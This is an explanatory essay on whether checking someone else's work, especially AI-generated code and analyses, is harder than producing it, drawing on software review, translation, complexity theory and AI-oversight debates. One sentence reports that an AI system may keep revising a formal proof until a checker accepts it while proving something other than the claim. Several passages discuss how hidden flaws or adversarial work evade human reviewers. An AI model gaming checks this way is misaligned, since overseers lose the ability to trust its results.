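# Why checking work you did not produce can be harder than producing it

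## What is being compared when checking is called harder than producing

People in most skilled trades check one another's work. Editors read drafts, auditors examine accounts, referees judge scientific papers, and programmers review each other's code. People usually assume that checking work takes less effort than producing it. If it took as much, handing the job to someone else would save the checker no effort.

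Some recent writers on artificial intelligence dispute the assumption. Feng and Liu (2026) do so most plainly in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, an essay about researchers who direct a study but hand most of the labour to AI systems. They argue that reviewing a 200-line script by someone else takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. They add that people often understate this effort.

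Feng and Liu offer no measurement for the claim, and its strength varies within the essay. Shortly after the remark about the script, they write that a researcher who delegates does "nearly as much cognitive work" as one who does not, and a summary table lists reviewing an AI system's output as taking as much effort as producing it. "More than", "nearly as much as" and "as much as" are separate claims, and evidence could support one while refuting another. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei defends the "as much as" version for some data-processing programs, where Wei says following someone else's code takes just as long as writing one's own. Spinellis makes a related complaint in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, about understanding rather than effort. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand will not get far without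 understanding it, but a reviewer can approve an AI system's change that has passed its automatic tests without understanding the code.

The question is old, but AI systems have made it pressing because they produce drafts, code and data analyses faster than people can read them. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes a recent case from mathematics. While mathematicians were still working through a long manuscript in which the AI company OpenAI claimed a major result, the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts across 372 families of problems. Some later had to be revised or withdrawn. At that rate, how much of the work anyone can rely on depends largely on how much effort it takes to check.

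### Terms

The *producer* is the person or machine that made a piece of work. The *checker* is a person who did not make it but must decide whether it is right. The *artifact* is the finished work the checker receives, such as a script, proof, summary or figure.

*Verification* means finding out, to a stated level of confidence, whether an artifact is correct and fit for its purpose. The definition includes the level of confidence because it greatly affects how much work is needed. A manager who wants to be fairly sure that a summary is not misleading can read it against two or three of its sources, while a hospital that wants to be nearly certain of a dosage table has to check every entry.

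A *choice point* is a place where the producer had more than one defensible option and chose one. In a data script, the producer may have dropped records with missing entries or filled them in, and may have reported a mean or a median. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, call such a place a fork and observe that any analysis of observational data rests on dozens of forks the reader can't see. A typing slip is not a choice point, since nobody would defend it, and a spell-checker can find it without knowing the producer's reasons. *Reconstruction* means recovering what the producer did at each choice point and why. Feng and Liu's claim depends on the idea that a competent checker cannot skip reconstruction.

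### Three meanings of "harder"

Saying that checking is harder than producing could mean that it takes more time, that it takes more mental effort, or that the checker misses more errors in the same amount of time.

Feng and Liu claim that checking a script takes more effort than writing it, but they concede in the same passage that writing it oneself is slower. On their account, delegating the script would save time but leave the reviewer more tired. A study that measures only time therefore cannot confirm or refute their claim, although it could settle the stronger claim many readers will take from it, which is that checking also takes longer.

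Translation researchers have for years distinguished time from effort, because professional translators now spend much of their day correcting machine output. *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* separates temporal effort (how long the correction takes), technical effort (the deletions, insertions and reorderings) and cognitive effort (the load on the translator's mind). Time is the easiest to measure, while researchers have to infer cognitive effort, for instance from where a translator looks and for how long. *Direction matters* cites an analysis of 90 million words in which correcting machine output was on average 66% faster than translating from scratch, though results for individual language pairs ranged from 130% faster to 7% slower. That average counts against any general claim that checking takes longer, particularly as the translators were repairing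 the text as well as checking it, but it does not measure how tiring the work was.

Software developers report fatigue of this kind. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a theory of code review from blog posts and forum threads by people who do it. One developer wrote that a few hours of reading AI-generated code was more draining than twice as long spent writing code. By that account, reviewing was more than twice as tiring per hour as writing. This is one person's impression, however, and Agarwal and colleagues treat their whole corpus as argument by practitioners rather than as measurement.

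Missed errors complicate both of the other meanings of "harder". A checker can always finish early by approving the work, so checking time means little without the number of errors caught. Suppose two reviewers each spend twenty minutes on a script that contains ten faults, and one finds eight while the other finds four. Measured by time alone, the job was equally hard for both. Agarwal and colleagues separate the efficiency of a review from its effectiveness for this reason, and they quote practitioners who say that polished AI code clears review faster because reviewers look at it less closely. A fall in review time may therefore mean that checking has become worse, while a proper check would still take just as long.

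If "harder" refers to missed errors, comparing checking with producing means asking whether a person who spends an hour checking someone else's script leaves more faults in it than they would leave in a script they spent an hour writing. Few people who call checking harder mean this, but this comparison matters most to whoever has to use the result.

### Three standards of checking

The difficulty of checking also depends on whether the checker has to establish that the answer is correct, that the reasoning behind it is sound, or that the work is fit for its purpose.

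An unsound method can produce a correct answer. In a familiar classroom joke, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. One multiplication confirms the answer, but the method gives wrong answers for almost any other fraction. The multiplication is enough if the teacher needs only this answer, but to judge whether the pupil can be trusted with the next fraction, the teacher has to look at the working.

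Engineers use a separate word, "validation," for checking that work is fit for its purpose. The glossary of NIST, the United States standards agency, defines "verification" as confirmation that work meets its specified requirements and "validation" as confirmation that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The broader sense of verification defined above includes both, since a person who relies on an artifact needs both.

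An experiment by Gao and Xiao shows how much the effort of producing a piece of work can differ from the effort of checking it. They gave 150 AI agents (AI systems that write and run their own code) the same records of trading in one large American investment fund from 2015 to 2024, and had each agent work alone on the same six questions. One question was how trading volume had changed. The middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variance was explained by whether they had measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that had chosen the same unit, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most a quarter of a point.

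Anyone with the data can check the arithmetic of one of these answers by rerunning the script. It is much harder to tell whether the answer fits its purpose. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, so a rise in the fund's price raises dollar volume even if people trade no more shares than before. Someone who wants to know how much money changes hands needs dollar volume, while someone who wants to know how many units of the fund change hands needs share volume. Rerunning the script won't show which one the reader wanted, and the choice may sit in a single line that doesn't look like a choice. A second opinion may not help either, because another analyst who used the same unit would get almost the same number and might well take the agreement for confirmation.

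The same gap appears in software. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-generated code changes. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in the title, consists of real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted). Some of the rejections concerned style and project conventions, which is a failure of fitness in code that may well work. Others were for code that broke something else or did not solve the problem, so the tests did not fully check even correctness. The AI models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and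 had one attempt each without feedback, so the result is better evidence of the gap between automatic tests and maintainers' review than of what current models can do.

Even a mathematical proof can pass one check and fail another. A computer can confirm that a formal proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a mathematician still has to decide whether that statement expresses the problem people wanted solved.

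However, correctness is not always the easy part to check. In one of Wei's examples, the sum of two 900-digit numbers, the purpose of the answer is clear, but checking it takes about as much work as doing the addition.

### Two comparisons

Complaints about checking often confuse two comparisons. Checking someone else's work can be compared with producing that work oneself or with checking one's own work. Feng and Liu make the first comparison in their sentence about the script, and evidence for the second does not support their claim.

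Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a script, 10 minutes to check it, and 30 minutes to check a colleague's version. Checking the colleague's script takes three times as long as checking her own, but half as long as writing one. If checking the colleague's script took 65 minutes instead, it would take longer than writing one, as the strong claim requires. But a careful programmer would also check her own script, for a total of 70 minutes, so delegating would still save her five minutes. In practice, delegating loses time only if checking takes longer than producing and self-checking combined, which is a stricter condition than the claim as people usually put it.

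Comparing checking with producing also requires considering the same person in both roles. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe a "temporal asymmetry" between fast generation by AI and slow evaluation by experts. This asymmetry is real and explains why unchecked work piles up, but it compares a machine's writing speed with a human's checking speed. If a machine writes a script in ten seconds and a programmer needs half an hour to check it, those times don't show whether she would have done better to write it herself. They also note that an expert may assess in minutes a claim that would take a novice days, so a comparison between one person's checking and another's producing may mostly reflect who knew the subject. METR designed its review form well in this respect, asking each maintainer how long the review took and how long they would need to write a proper change from scratch. METR's published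 results cover the decisions to accept or reject, but do not compare the two times.

Some of the literature comparing checking one's own work with checking someone else's is speculative. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that people find it more exhausting to check AI text than to edit their own prose. According to the paper, when someone types, the brain predicts the result of each movement and notices a mismatch almost automatically. A reader has no such prediction for machine-written text and has to rely more on slow, deliberate attention to meaning. Even if this is right, the argument compares only two kinds of checking and doesn't compare either with the effort of writing the text.

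The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with a text also makes its errors harder to catch, though writers are notorious for reading past their own mistakes. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* summarises experiments in which people got to know a passage before proofreading it. In some, earlier reading made them faster and more accurate, while in another they caught fewer errors the better they knew the text. Other experiments suggest that typing out a passage helps people spot misspellings in it later, but that writing their own essay from its contents does not.

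AI agents blur the line between one's own work and another's. A developer who tells an agent what to build knows the purpose of the code but did not make the choices inside it. Agarwal and colleagues encountered this problem when they examined public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. For 40.1% of the changes by AI agents, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had set the agent to work; the corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes receive more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Under the definitions above, the developer is a checker because the agent made the choices that need reconstruction, but has the advantage of knowing what the code was meant to do.

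## The argument that a checker must rebuild the producer's reasoning

Feng and Liu base their claim about the 200-line script on the writer knowing more about it than the reviewer. The writer understands the script by the time it runs, and Feng and Liu say this understanding "comes for free". A reviewer has to work it out from the finished text.

### What the producer knows and the artifact leaves out

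A producer makes decisions one at a time, with the earlier ones already settled, and she knows which options she rejected and why. She also tests the work as she goes. If a script that ran five minutes ago now crashes, the fault is probably in the lines she has just added.

The finished work contains the option the producer took at each point and little else. A checker therefore has to find where the producer made choices, including any the work never mentions, decide which option was right each time, and compare it with what the producer did. The producer also had to decide which option was right, but didn't have to search for the choices.

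Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, calls the missing material the "Decision Shadow" of a commit (a saved change to a program) and illustrates it with an imagined change to a login system. The new code responds to every error code in the 400s by renewing the user's session. The developer chose this broad error handling because the login service sends inconsistent codes when a session expires, and had rejected two alternatives, one because it broke a security policy and the other because it created a timing fault. A reviewer who knew none of this could easily mistake the broad handling for carelessness and might narrow it, bringing the original problem back. Stetsenko wants developers to record such reasons in each commit message, but has not yet tested whether this helps.

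Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how much developers leave out. For *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, they studied 63 commits from five well-known open-source projects, reading everything public that they could link to each one, including code comments, bug reports and review discussions. They could tell what the change was meant to achieve for 61 commits, but why it was needed for only 34. For 9 commits they found alternatives that the developers had discussed but not used, and for 2 they found evidence that the change worked. A change with no recorded alternative may have had none, or the developers may have discussed others in private chats that the study left out. Still, a reviewer with only the code would have found less than the researchers did. One commit removed a networking feature with the message "Dropping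 ALPN support". The reason, a bug in Android 4.4 that could crash programs, appeared only in a code comment and two bug reports.

The researchers spent about 83 hours recovering the reasons, or nearly 80 minutes per commit, although no commit changed more than 206 lines. That figure overstates the time one reviewer would need, because two people labelled every sentence separately and then settled their disagreements. It also does not show that reconstructing the reasons took longer than producing the commits, because nobody timed the original developers.

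### A worked example

Suppose an online shop wants to know how long its deliveries take, and an analyst writes a script that reports an average of 3.4 days. Along the way the analyst faced six choices with two options each:

- leave out cancelled orders, or keep them
- drop records that have no delivery date, or fill in the promised date
- remove duplicate records, or count them twice
- start the clock when the customer orders, or when the parcel leaves the warehouse
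- count calendar days, or working days
- report the mean, or the median

Six two-way choices allow 2⁶ = 64 possible scripts. If all 64 are equally likely, identifying the right one takes six bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that 8 of the scripts produce a figure that rounds to 3.4. Someone who sees only that figure can rule out the other 56, but still needs three bits, half of the original six, to identify which of the 8 the analyst used, since 2³ = 8. Those 8 scripts may differ from one another on all six choices, so the figure may not settle any of them.

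Extracting even the three bits from the figure takes a lot of work. To learn which 8 of the 64 versions of the script fit, the checker needs the data, a list of the six choices and the result of each version. A computer can run the versions in moments, but a person has to write the list. If she leaves out the choice about duplicates, she will try only 32 versions and may settle on a combination that gives 3.4 days by coincidence.

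With the code, the checker can in principle find out exactly what the analyst did. However, some choices leave no trace in the code. If the analyst never thought about duplicates, the script counts duplicated records twice, and the checker will notice only if she thinks to look for a line that removes them. Choices can also depend on one another. Cancelled orders never arrive, so they have no delivery date. A script that drops records without a delivery date therefore removes cancelled orders too, even if no line refers to them. A script that fills in the promised date instead counts cancelled orders as delivered, unless another line removes them. The checker therefore has to understand how the script handles missing delivery dates before she can tell whether it treats cancelled orders correctly.

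The checker also can't tell from the code why the analyst made this choice. He may have measured delivery time from dispatch because the shop wanted to compare couriers, or because the dispatch date was the first date in the file. The code would be the same either way, but only the comparison of couriers is a reason to accept it.

If the analyst writes down his reasons, the checker no longer has to work out most of them herself. A note that the clock starts at dispatch "because the report compares couriers" takes a minute to check against the shop's request. A note that the shop's system has already removed duplicates takes one search of the data. The checker still has to judge whether each reason is true and good enough. She also has to watch for choices the analyst made without noticing, such as how to treat an order that arrived in two parcels, because he cannot have written down a reason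 for those.

### An account of the costs

A simple comparison of the work involved shows when checking would take more work than producing, if the argument is right. The comparison is an illustration, not a published result.

*Cost of producing = search + judgment + execution*

*Cost of checking = reconstruction + judgment + comparison*

Search means finding an approach, including the dead ends. Judgment means deciding which option is right at each choice point. Execution means carrying out the work and testing it. Comparison means setting what the producer did against what the checker thinks is right. If the same person could take either role and would apply the same standard in both, judgment takes the same amount of work in each. Checking is then harder than producing only when rebuilding the producer's reasoning and comparison together take more work than search and execution.

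The cancellation is only approximate, because a lenient checker may ask only whether the producer's chosen option is defensible, which is often easier than choosing one. The account also assumes that the checker does the job properly, so it leaves out missed errors.

The invented figures below, in minutes, show how the balance can shift.

| Case | Search + execution | Judgment | Reconstruction + comparison | Producing | Checking |
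|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard number puzzle | 42 | 0 | 3 | 42 | 3 |
| Delivery script, ordinary analyst | 30 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 55 |
| Delivery script, expert who writes faster but reads no faster | 15 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| Delivery script, expert who writes and reads faster | 15 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 30 |

Solving a number puzzle such as a sudoku takes a long search, but a checker doesn't need to reconstruct the solver's reasoning. Whether a completed grid obeys the rules doesn't depend on how the solver arrived at it. On this account, checking should therefore take far less work than solving.

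If a checker must rebuild the producer's reasoning, routine work with many unstated choices can be harder to check than to produce. An analyst who has written dozens of similar scripts spends little time searching for an approach, so delegating another one saves little time. The analyst must still reconstruct each unstated choice to check the result. This is awkward for anyone who delegates routine work because it seems the safest to hand over.

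Experts can find and carry out a solution quickly, which makes checking more likely to take them longer than doing the work themselves, but they may also be quick to reconstruct someone else's reasoning. Whether they should check or produce depends on which of the two their experience speeds up more. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of people who program by conversing with AI systems, describes experienced programmers scanning generated code quickly and comparing it with other files. One of them saw an AI system building diagrams out of low-level web code and immediately suspected that a ready-made library existed. The study doesn't compare the time they spent reading the code with the time they would have needed to write it, so it doesn't show whether checking was faster for them.

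### Longer work and deeper reasoning

Feng and Liu argue that the problem gets worse as tasks become more complex. In their view, once there is a plan, the effort needed to generate an artifact grows roughly in line with its length. The effort needed to verify it grows with both its length and its depth of inference, meaning how far its conclusions rest on earlier conclusions. A verifier who skips a level may miss an error that affects everything built on it. The cancelled orders are a small example, since a checker who looked at each choice separately would misjudge them.

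Deeper reasoning makes an argument harder to produce and, plausibly, harder to check. Feng and Liu's comparison obscures the added difficulty of producing it in two ways. They count the effort of generation only "once a plan is fixed", which leaves out the search for a plan, where depth adds to the producer's work. They also attribute most of the effort of generation to the machine, so they are not comparing one person in both roles. To show that a person would do better to write a long argument than to check it, they would need to show that the effort of reconstruction grows faster with depth than the effort of search and execution, and they give no reason to think so.

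A related weakness is that their examples don't show that checking takes more mental work than producing. They point out that auditing an experiment's code takes the same expertise as building it, and that verifying an analysis takes the same statistical knowledge as choosing one. In the account above, that expertise is part of judgment, which the producer and the checker both need. The examples support the milder claim that checking takes nearly as much mental work as producing.

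### When the producer's understanding is missing

The reconstruction argument is much older than AI-written code. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding and the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, programmers know how each part of a program corresponds to something in the world, why the part is the way it is, and how to adapt the program when needs change. He thought documents could not fully convey any of this.

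His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full program text, extensive design notes and access to the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. These additions would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives.

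Naur called it "strictly impossible" for a new team to rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, though a few lines later he made the weaker claim that such attempts are costly at best. He advised a team that inherits a program without its programmers to throw the text away and solve the problem afresh, since this would cost no more and possibly less. This is close to the claim that checking costs more than producing. But Naur was writing about large programs that people must keep modifying, and a checker may be able to tell whether a script's answer is right without understanding the script well enough to redesign it. Naur's evidence also consists of cases he knew at first or second hand. In the same paper, he complained that people recommend programming methods without controlled experiments, but he offered none for his own claim about cost.

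The compiler story also counts against the simple version of the argument. When the original authors reviewed the second group's proposals, they were checking work they had not produced, but they did it instantly because they understood the compiler the proposals were meant to fit. On this evidence, having the relevant theory makes checking easy, and producing the work is only one way to acquire that theory.

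Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies Naur's idea to code written by AI. Storey argues that writing even messy code leaves a developer with at least a partial mental model of it, whereas a developer can accept generated code without forming one. In a course Storey taught, one student team, eight weeks into building a product, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something, and nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey recommends that people record their intentions when they make a decision, because recovering them later can be difficult or impossible. Intentions may be harder to recover from generated code than from code a person wrote, since, as *Towards Actionable Visualization* (2026) points out, no one wrote the generated code with a human reader in mind.

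*Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues, contrary to Naur, that the theory of a program written by AI coding agents must exist outside any mind, mostly in the code, because the agents remember nothing from one session to the next. People can then inspect the theory and run it. This is a fair reply to the claim that the theory can exist only in programmers' heads, but it covers only the part of the theory that the code contains. The delivery script contains every step used to calculate the 3.4 days, but it may contain nothing about why the clock starts at the warehouse.

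In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) makes a similar argument about scientific papers. While writing, an author has in mind something like a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, linked by which depend on which. Some of this structure is lost when the author turns it into prose. The author leaves out assumptions that would be tedious to list, and may admit a limitation in one paragraph without connecting it to the claims it weakens. Ma argues that every reader who wants to check the claims therefore has to rebuild the network, which the author only had to build once.

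Ma's argument is about the total effort of the author and all the readers, and it can hold even where checking takes each reader much less effort than producing the work took. Suppose a paper takes 400 hours to write and five hours to check. If 100 people check it separately, they spend 500 hours, more than the author did. If the author took ten extra hours to set out the structure and this saved each reader one hour, the total would fall by 90 hours. These numbers are invented, and Ma does not measure the effort either.

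Ma adds that an AI system may produce the prose without any underlying network, a possibility that the usual form of the argument ignores. The checker must then build a line of reasoning for the first time rather than recover one, and may find that no sound one fits the text. Ma thinks checking whether a claim holds takes a lot of work because of the form in which scientists publish, not because of the nature of checking, so a different form could reduce that work.

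### The motor-prediction proposal

In April 2026, *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* offered an explanation that does not depend on choice points: a typist's brain predicts the result of each keystroke, while a reader of AI-generated text has no such prediction to rely on. If a keystroke goes wrong, the brain signals an error within 50 to 100 milliseconds, before the typist is aware of the mistake. Judging a text by its meaning takes at least 400 milliseconds. The paper adds that fluent text may not trigger the brain's rapid response to odd wording, leaving the reader with no early warning of a false statement.

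The paper describes only a shift in the balance between kinds of monitoring, and allows that the brain's general error-detection systems also work on other people's text. It presents the idea that this shift will create bottlenecks across whole organisations as a hypothesis with some early support from healthcare. The research on movement is well established, but the paper's step from that research to the effort of checking is an inference. It cites no experiment that measured people's brain activity while they checked AI text and text they had typed themselves.

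Even if the mechanism works as described, it probably has little to do with the errors that matter most. The signal detects when a finger hits the wrong key. An analyst who types "median" when she should have used the mean makes the movements she intended, so her motor system registers no mistake. The signal also occurs only during typing, so when she rereads the script the next day, she has no more motor prediction to rely on than a stranger would.

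An experiment could test the proposal by having people check some passages they had typed and others they had dictated. They would know the reasoning behind both, but would have made keystroke predictions only for the typed ones. If the dictated passages were no harder to check, any advantage in checking one's own work would have to come from something other than those predictions, such as knowing the reasoning behind it.

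### Checking without reconstruction

Contrary to the reconstruction argument, a competent checker often doesn't have to recover the producer's choices. The shop's manager could ask the courier for its own delivery records, or draw fifty orders at random and work out the times by hand. She would have to decide what counts as a delivery time, but she wouldn't have to find out what the analyst decided. If her figure is close to 3.4 days, she has good evidence for the answer without reading the script.

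Quicker tests can expose some mistakes. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, recommends consistency checks, such as confirming that the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs, and notes that they are necessary but not sufficient. For the delivery script, the number of records in the average plus the number left out should equal the number in the file. This test would catch a script that lost records by accident, but not one that counted duplicates twice. Some answers also come with a certificate that allows a quick and conclusive check, though a delivery average has no obvious one.

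An independent check can also confirm the wrong thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, what a tool runs, and the tool's verdict. If the tool is reliable, its verdict is true of what it ran, but what it ran may not match the claim. Tests might confirm that the script correctly measures the time from warehouse to door, while the shop's report presents the figure as the time from order to door. According to the paper, AI systems can widen this gap. If success means only that a proof-checking program accepts the result, an AI system will keep revising its formal version of an argument until it passes, and may end up proving something different from what the author argued.

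Checkers can also avoid reconstructing the producer's reasoning by doing the task themselves and comparing the results. This takes search, judgment, execution and comparison, so checking an answer need take no more than roughly the work of producing one and comparing the two. If the delivery script would take 50 minutes to write and 55 to check by reading, the manager can write her own version and throw the other away, as Naur advised for inherited programs.

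The option of redoing the work does not firmly limit how long checking takes, because a checker may read for half an hour before she realises that writing would have been quicker. If she then produces her own result and it disagrees with the original, she has to find out which choice made the difference, which again means reconstructing the producer's reasoning, though more narrowly. If the results agree, she and the producer may have made the same questionable choice, as Gao and Xiao's agents did when they measured trading volume in the same unit.

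Reviewers also skip reconstruction because they trust the author. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 52.6% of respondents selected trusting the author's reasoning as one of the ways they verify complicated logic in a colleague's code change. For changes written by AI, only 15.0% selected trusting the output if its tests passed. The two options are worded differently, and people may misreport their own habits. Even so, the gap suggests that AI code may feel harder to check partly because reviewers can no longer justify skipping the work by trusting the author. Some respondents said they would reject a change written by AI until a person had explained it or written it themselves.

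## When theory says checking is cheaper than finding

Unlike Feng and Liu, computer scientists tend to start from the intuition that confirming an answer takes far less work than finding it. For some problems, such as Sudoku, this is plainly true. To check a completed grid, a person searches the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for repeated digits and makes sure that the solver didn't change the printed clues.

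### P and NP

The formal version of this intuition concerns a class of yes-or-no problems called NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, extra information that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly without redoing the search. For "does this grid puzzle have a solution?", the certificate is the completed grid. For "does this number have a factor between 2 and some limit?", it is the factor, which can be confirmed with one division. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

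Factoring shows how wide the gap can be. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

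If the conjecture is true, no method can quickly solve every Sudoku as the grids get larger, although a completed grid remains quick to check. Factoring might still have a quick method that nobody has found. The conjecture implies much less about people checking each other's work. It concerns how a computer's work grows as problems get larger, so strictly it doesn't apply to a nine-by-nine puzzle or a 200-line script, or to how tiring either is to read. It also doesn't help with questions outside NP. Many questions checkers face, such as whether a summary misleads its readers, have no agreed test that a computer could run.

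### Wei and Leike on everyday work

Wei applies the intuition to ordinary tasks under the name "asymmetry of verification". He points out that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. This example relies on a low standard of checking. Someone who posts a photo and sees it appear learns that the site works for her at that moment, but not whether it leaks private messages.

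Wei considers data-processing programs about as hard to check as to write, and he lists other tasks that take longer to verify than to propose. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli that someone can suggest in one sentence would take years to test.

He also notes that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests can replace a tedious reading of code. Someone still has to write the tests, so this saves the most effort when the same tests check many solutions, as on programming exercise websites. For a one-off job like the delivery script, writing thorough tests could easily take as long as writing the script.

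In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) claimed more broadly that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Jan Leike was then working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He hoped that AI systems could do much of this research while people evaluated the results. He argued that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that people can compare smartphones without being able to build one.

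His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. In his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, but they would agree on 62.5% if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Two committees can also agree because both overlooked the same error. In those 12 hours, the reviewers judge whether a paper deserves a place at the conference, which is a much lower standard than finding out whether its results are right.

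Leike allows for exceptions, such as that signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. He also leaves open whether code is easier to evaluate than to write when the reviewer can't run it, for instance because it may contain an attack. Rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. So even a defender of the principle accepts that checking may be harder than producing when the checker distrusts the producer and can only read the work.

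### Wentworth's halting program

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputes the principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people take their intuition from problems in NP, which are by definition those whose solutions are easy to verify. He considers the claim that verification is easier than generation much less impressive when it is limited to those problems.

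His counterexample is that writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is easier than checking whether a given program halts. Anyone can write a program that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

In this example, the producer needs only one program and can choose an easy one, while the checker must be ready for any program. As one commenter pointed out, the simplest halting programs are also simple to verify, since a program with no loops or recursion has to stop. The example therefore matters for delegated work only if producers hand over work that is hard to check.

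A critic in the comments doubted that this has to be a problem, and compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The producer can easily meet the requirement by piling up twelve inches. Measuring a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would take precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the checker can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if she asks for a program that halts and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic, she can send it back.

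This is good practical advice. A manager who can't tell how the delivery script treats cancelled orders can ask for a version that handles them in one labelled line, and an AI system will produce it in seconds. But she can only send back what she notices is unclear. A reply defending Wentworth's post objected that an adversary may look for work that the checker will mistake for a clear case.

The defender also argued that the everyday experience behind the principle makes checking look easier than it is in general, because people mostly delegate work that is easy to check. Reviewing a paper, the defender said, is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The critic answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either. This reply is fair,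 since a comparison should hold both tasks to the same standard, but it doesn't show which task gets harder faster as the standard rises.

The two came closest to agreeing about security. The critic accepted that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a checker has to search everywhere. But once someone points to the flaw, confirming it is usually easy. The critic asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even then. The defender replied that examples too hard to recognise would also go unnoticed, so their absence proves little, and suggested looking in a contest for deliberately obscure code. The critic had looked at entries to a similar contest, for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the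 tricks once someone pointed them out. For software, the critic also had a good answer to the worry about unnoticed examples, which is that someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows the explanation.

In a later post, *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks verification is generally easy. Some readers disputed that this was Christiano's view. One also objected that verification can be easier than generation without being easy. A buyer may never notice some of a refrigerator's faults, but noticing them could still be easier than building a better refrigerator.

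### The same number with and without its history

Another commenter on the halting post suggested a better example, the task of producing a semiprime, which is a number made by multiplying two primes. Suppose a producer picks the primes 89 and 97, does one multiplication, and hands over only the product, 8,633.

A checker who has only 8,633 must look for a factor. If she tries the primes in order, starting with 2, she needs 24 divisions, because 89 is the 24th prime. She never has to go past 92, since a composite number has at least one prime factor no larger than its square root. Dividing by 89 gives 97, and she can stop there, because any smaller prime factor of 97 would also divide 8,633 and she would have found it already.

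If the producer includes the factors, the checker multiplies 89 by 97 and confirms that both are prime. Both are below 121 (11 × 11), so she only has to check that neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This replaces 24 divisions of a four-digit number with one multiplication and eight easy divisions.

The producer's history, the two primes she started from, serves as the certificate. According to the reconstruction argument, supplying it removes most of the work of reconstruction. This also explains why factoring can seem to support both sides. In Cook's example, the factors were the answer the producer had to find, so the checker received them automatically. Here she used the factors to make the answer, and she can leave them out.

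For larger numbers, the difference determines whether anyone can check the work. Nobody could factor Cook's product of two 1,000-digit primes by trial division, but a checker who had the factors could multiply them immediately. Proving that numbers of that size are prime also takes a lot of computation, but Cook notes that a producer can supply certificates of primality as well.

The example also shows that a checker can't always fall back on doing the task herself. She can redo the delivery calculation and compare her figure with 3.4 days, but making her own semiprime doesn't help her determine whether 8,633 is one. If any semiprime will do, she can use hers instead, but to judge 8,633 itself she needs either the search or the certificate.

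Most records of how work was done are weaker certificates than a pair of factors, which a checker can verify by multiplying them. An analyst's notes on his reasons can help a checker see where to look, but no calculation proves that his choices were right.

### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

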